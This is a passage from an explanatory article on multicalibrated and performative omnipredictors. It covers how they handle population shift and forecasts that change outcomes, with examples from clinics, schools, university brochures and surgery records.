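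| Aged 75 and over | 86.3% | 4.2 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Hispanic | 10.2% | 8.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

The correction reduced the random forest's error in 11 of the 12 groups examined, and the corrected forest did better than overall reweighting in nine. However, the correction made the estimates for people over 75 worse, which matters to some users. A second test used survey data on voting and artificially enlarged the differences between populations. A predictor corrected with decision trees had considerable errors when those differences followed a logistic formula instead of a tree, so developers have to guess what kinds of change are likely.

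Later work applies the same idea to other tasks. *HappyMap* (2023) extends it to prediction and uncertainty estimates for unseen populations, and *Multi-CATE* (2024) applies it to estimating treatment effects. According to *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026), multicalibrated predictors match and often beat reweighting, overall and within subgroups.

*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) extends the guarantee from correct averages to good decisions, which correct averages alone don't ensure. The expected loss in a new population equals the average, over the training population, of the loss multiplied by the weight. Developers can therefore build one omnipredictor for all the populations by including these weighted losses in the training checks. The paper's upper limit on the predictor's size grows with the square of the largest weight, so allowing for patients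 who are ten times as common as in training could require a predictor 100 times as large.

All these guarantees for changed populations assume that patients with the same features have the same risk everywhere. Suppose young patients at the new clinic have a risk of 0.3 instead of 0.1 because they spend more time in the sun, which isn't one of the model's features. Reweighting by age can't correct for this. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) handles such changes with checks that depend on outcomes as well as features. The checks must include the ratio of the new to the old probability of each combination of features and outcome, so developers again need to anticipate the change.

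Developers can help new users by publishing the mix of features in the training data and the range of weights they checked. A clinic can compare its patients with these before it knows any diagnoses, but it has to collect some outcomes of its own to find out whether the risks themselves have changed.

### Forecasts that change outcomes

Kim and Perdomo focus on forecasts that affect the outcomes they predict. For example, American schools use early-warning systems to find students who might not graduate, and then try to help them. If the help works, the students graduate and the original forecasts look wrong.

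To handle this, Kim and Perdomo assume that a decision can change a person's outcome but not their features, so the true probability $p^*(x,a)$ depends on both the features $x$ and the action $a$. A performative omnipredictor estimates a probability for each available action, and the user compares the actions' expected losses, calculating each from that action's probability. The standard is the same as for an ordinary omnipredictor, except that each rule's loss depends on the outcomes that the rule itself would bring about.

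Users can now want opposite things. In a variation on one of the paper's examples, a university sends each applicant one of two brochures. Half of the applicants have a 70% chance of choosing science after the first brochure and a 30% chance after the second. The chances are reversed for the other half. The science faculty wants more science students and the arts faculty wants fewer.

If the university sends the brochures at random, half of each group chooses science, so a forecast based on the applicant alone is always 0.5. A logistic regression that adds separate effects for the type of applicant and the brochure also always gives 0.5, because neither is correlated with the choice on its own. These forecasts are useless to both faculties. A model with a separate probability for each combination of applicant and brochure lets the science faculty raise the share of science students to 70%,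 or the arts faculty lower it to 30%.

Accuracy can be a harmful goal in this setting. Suppose patients have an even chance of survival with a treatment and are certain to die without it. Deaths are easier to predict if nobody gets the treatment, so a user who cared only about squared forecast error would withhold it.

Kim and Perdomo prove that performative omnipredictors exist for any bounded losses, and that developers can learn them by repeatedly comparing real outcomes with simulated ones. The number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of losses and benchmark rules. But the data must come from an experiment that assigned actions at random. Ordinary hospital records could make surgery look harmful, for example, if surgeons mostly operate on the sickest patients. Kim and Perdomo leave learning from such records to future work.

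The framework also excludes cases where people change their features to get a better decision, such as borrowers who rearrange their accounts to improve a credit score. It doesn't cover effects on other people, such as when one person's vaccination protects a neighbour.

Developers should state beside each probability which action it assumes and whether the data behind it came from a randomized experiment. Suppose a type of lesion recurs in 5% of patients because doctors nearly always remove it, but would recur in 40% without surgery. A model trained on patient records from current practice would correctly forecast 5% under that practice. A hospital that mistook this for the risk without surgery might stop operating, and its patients would then face the 40% risk.
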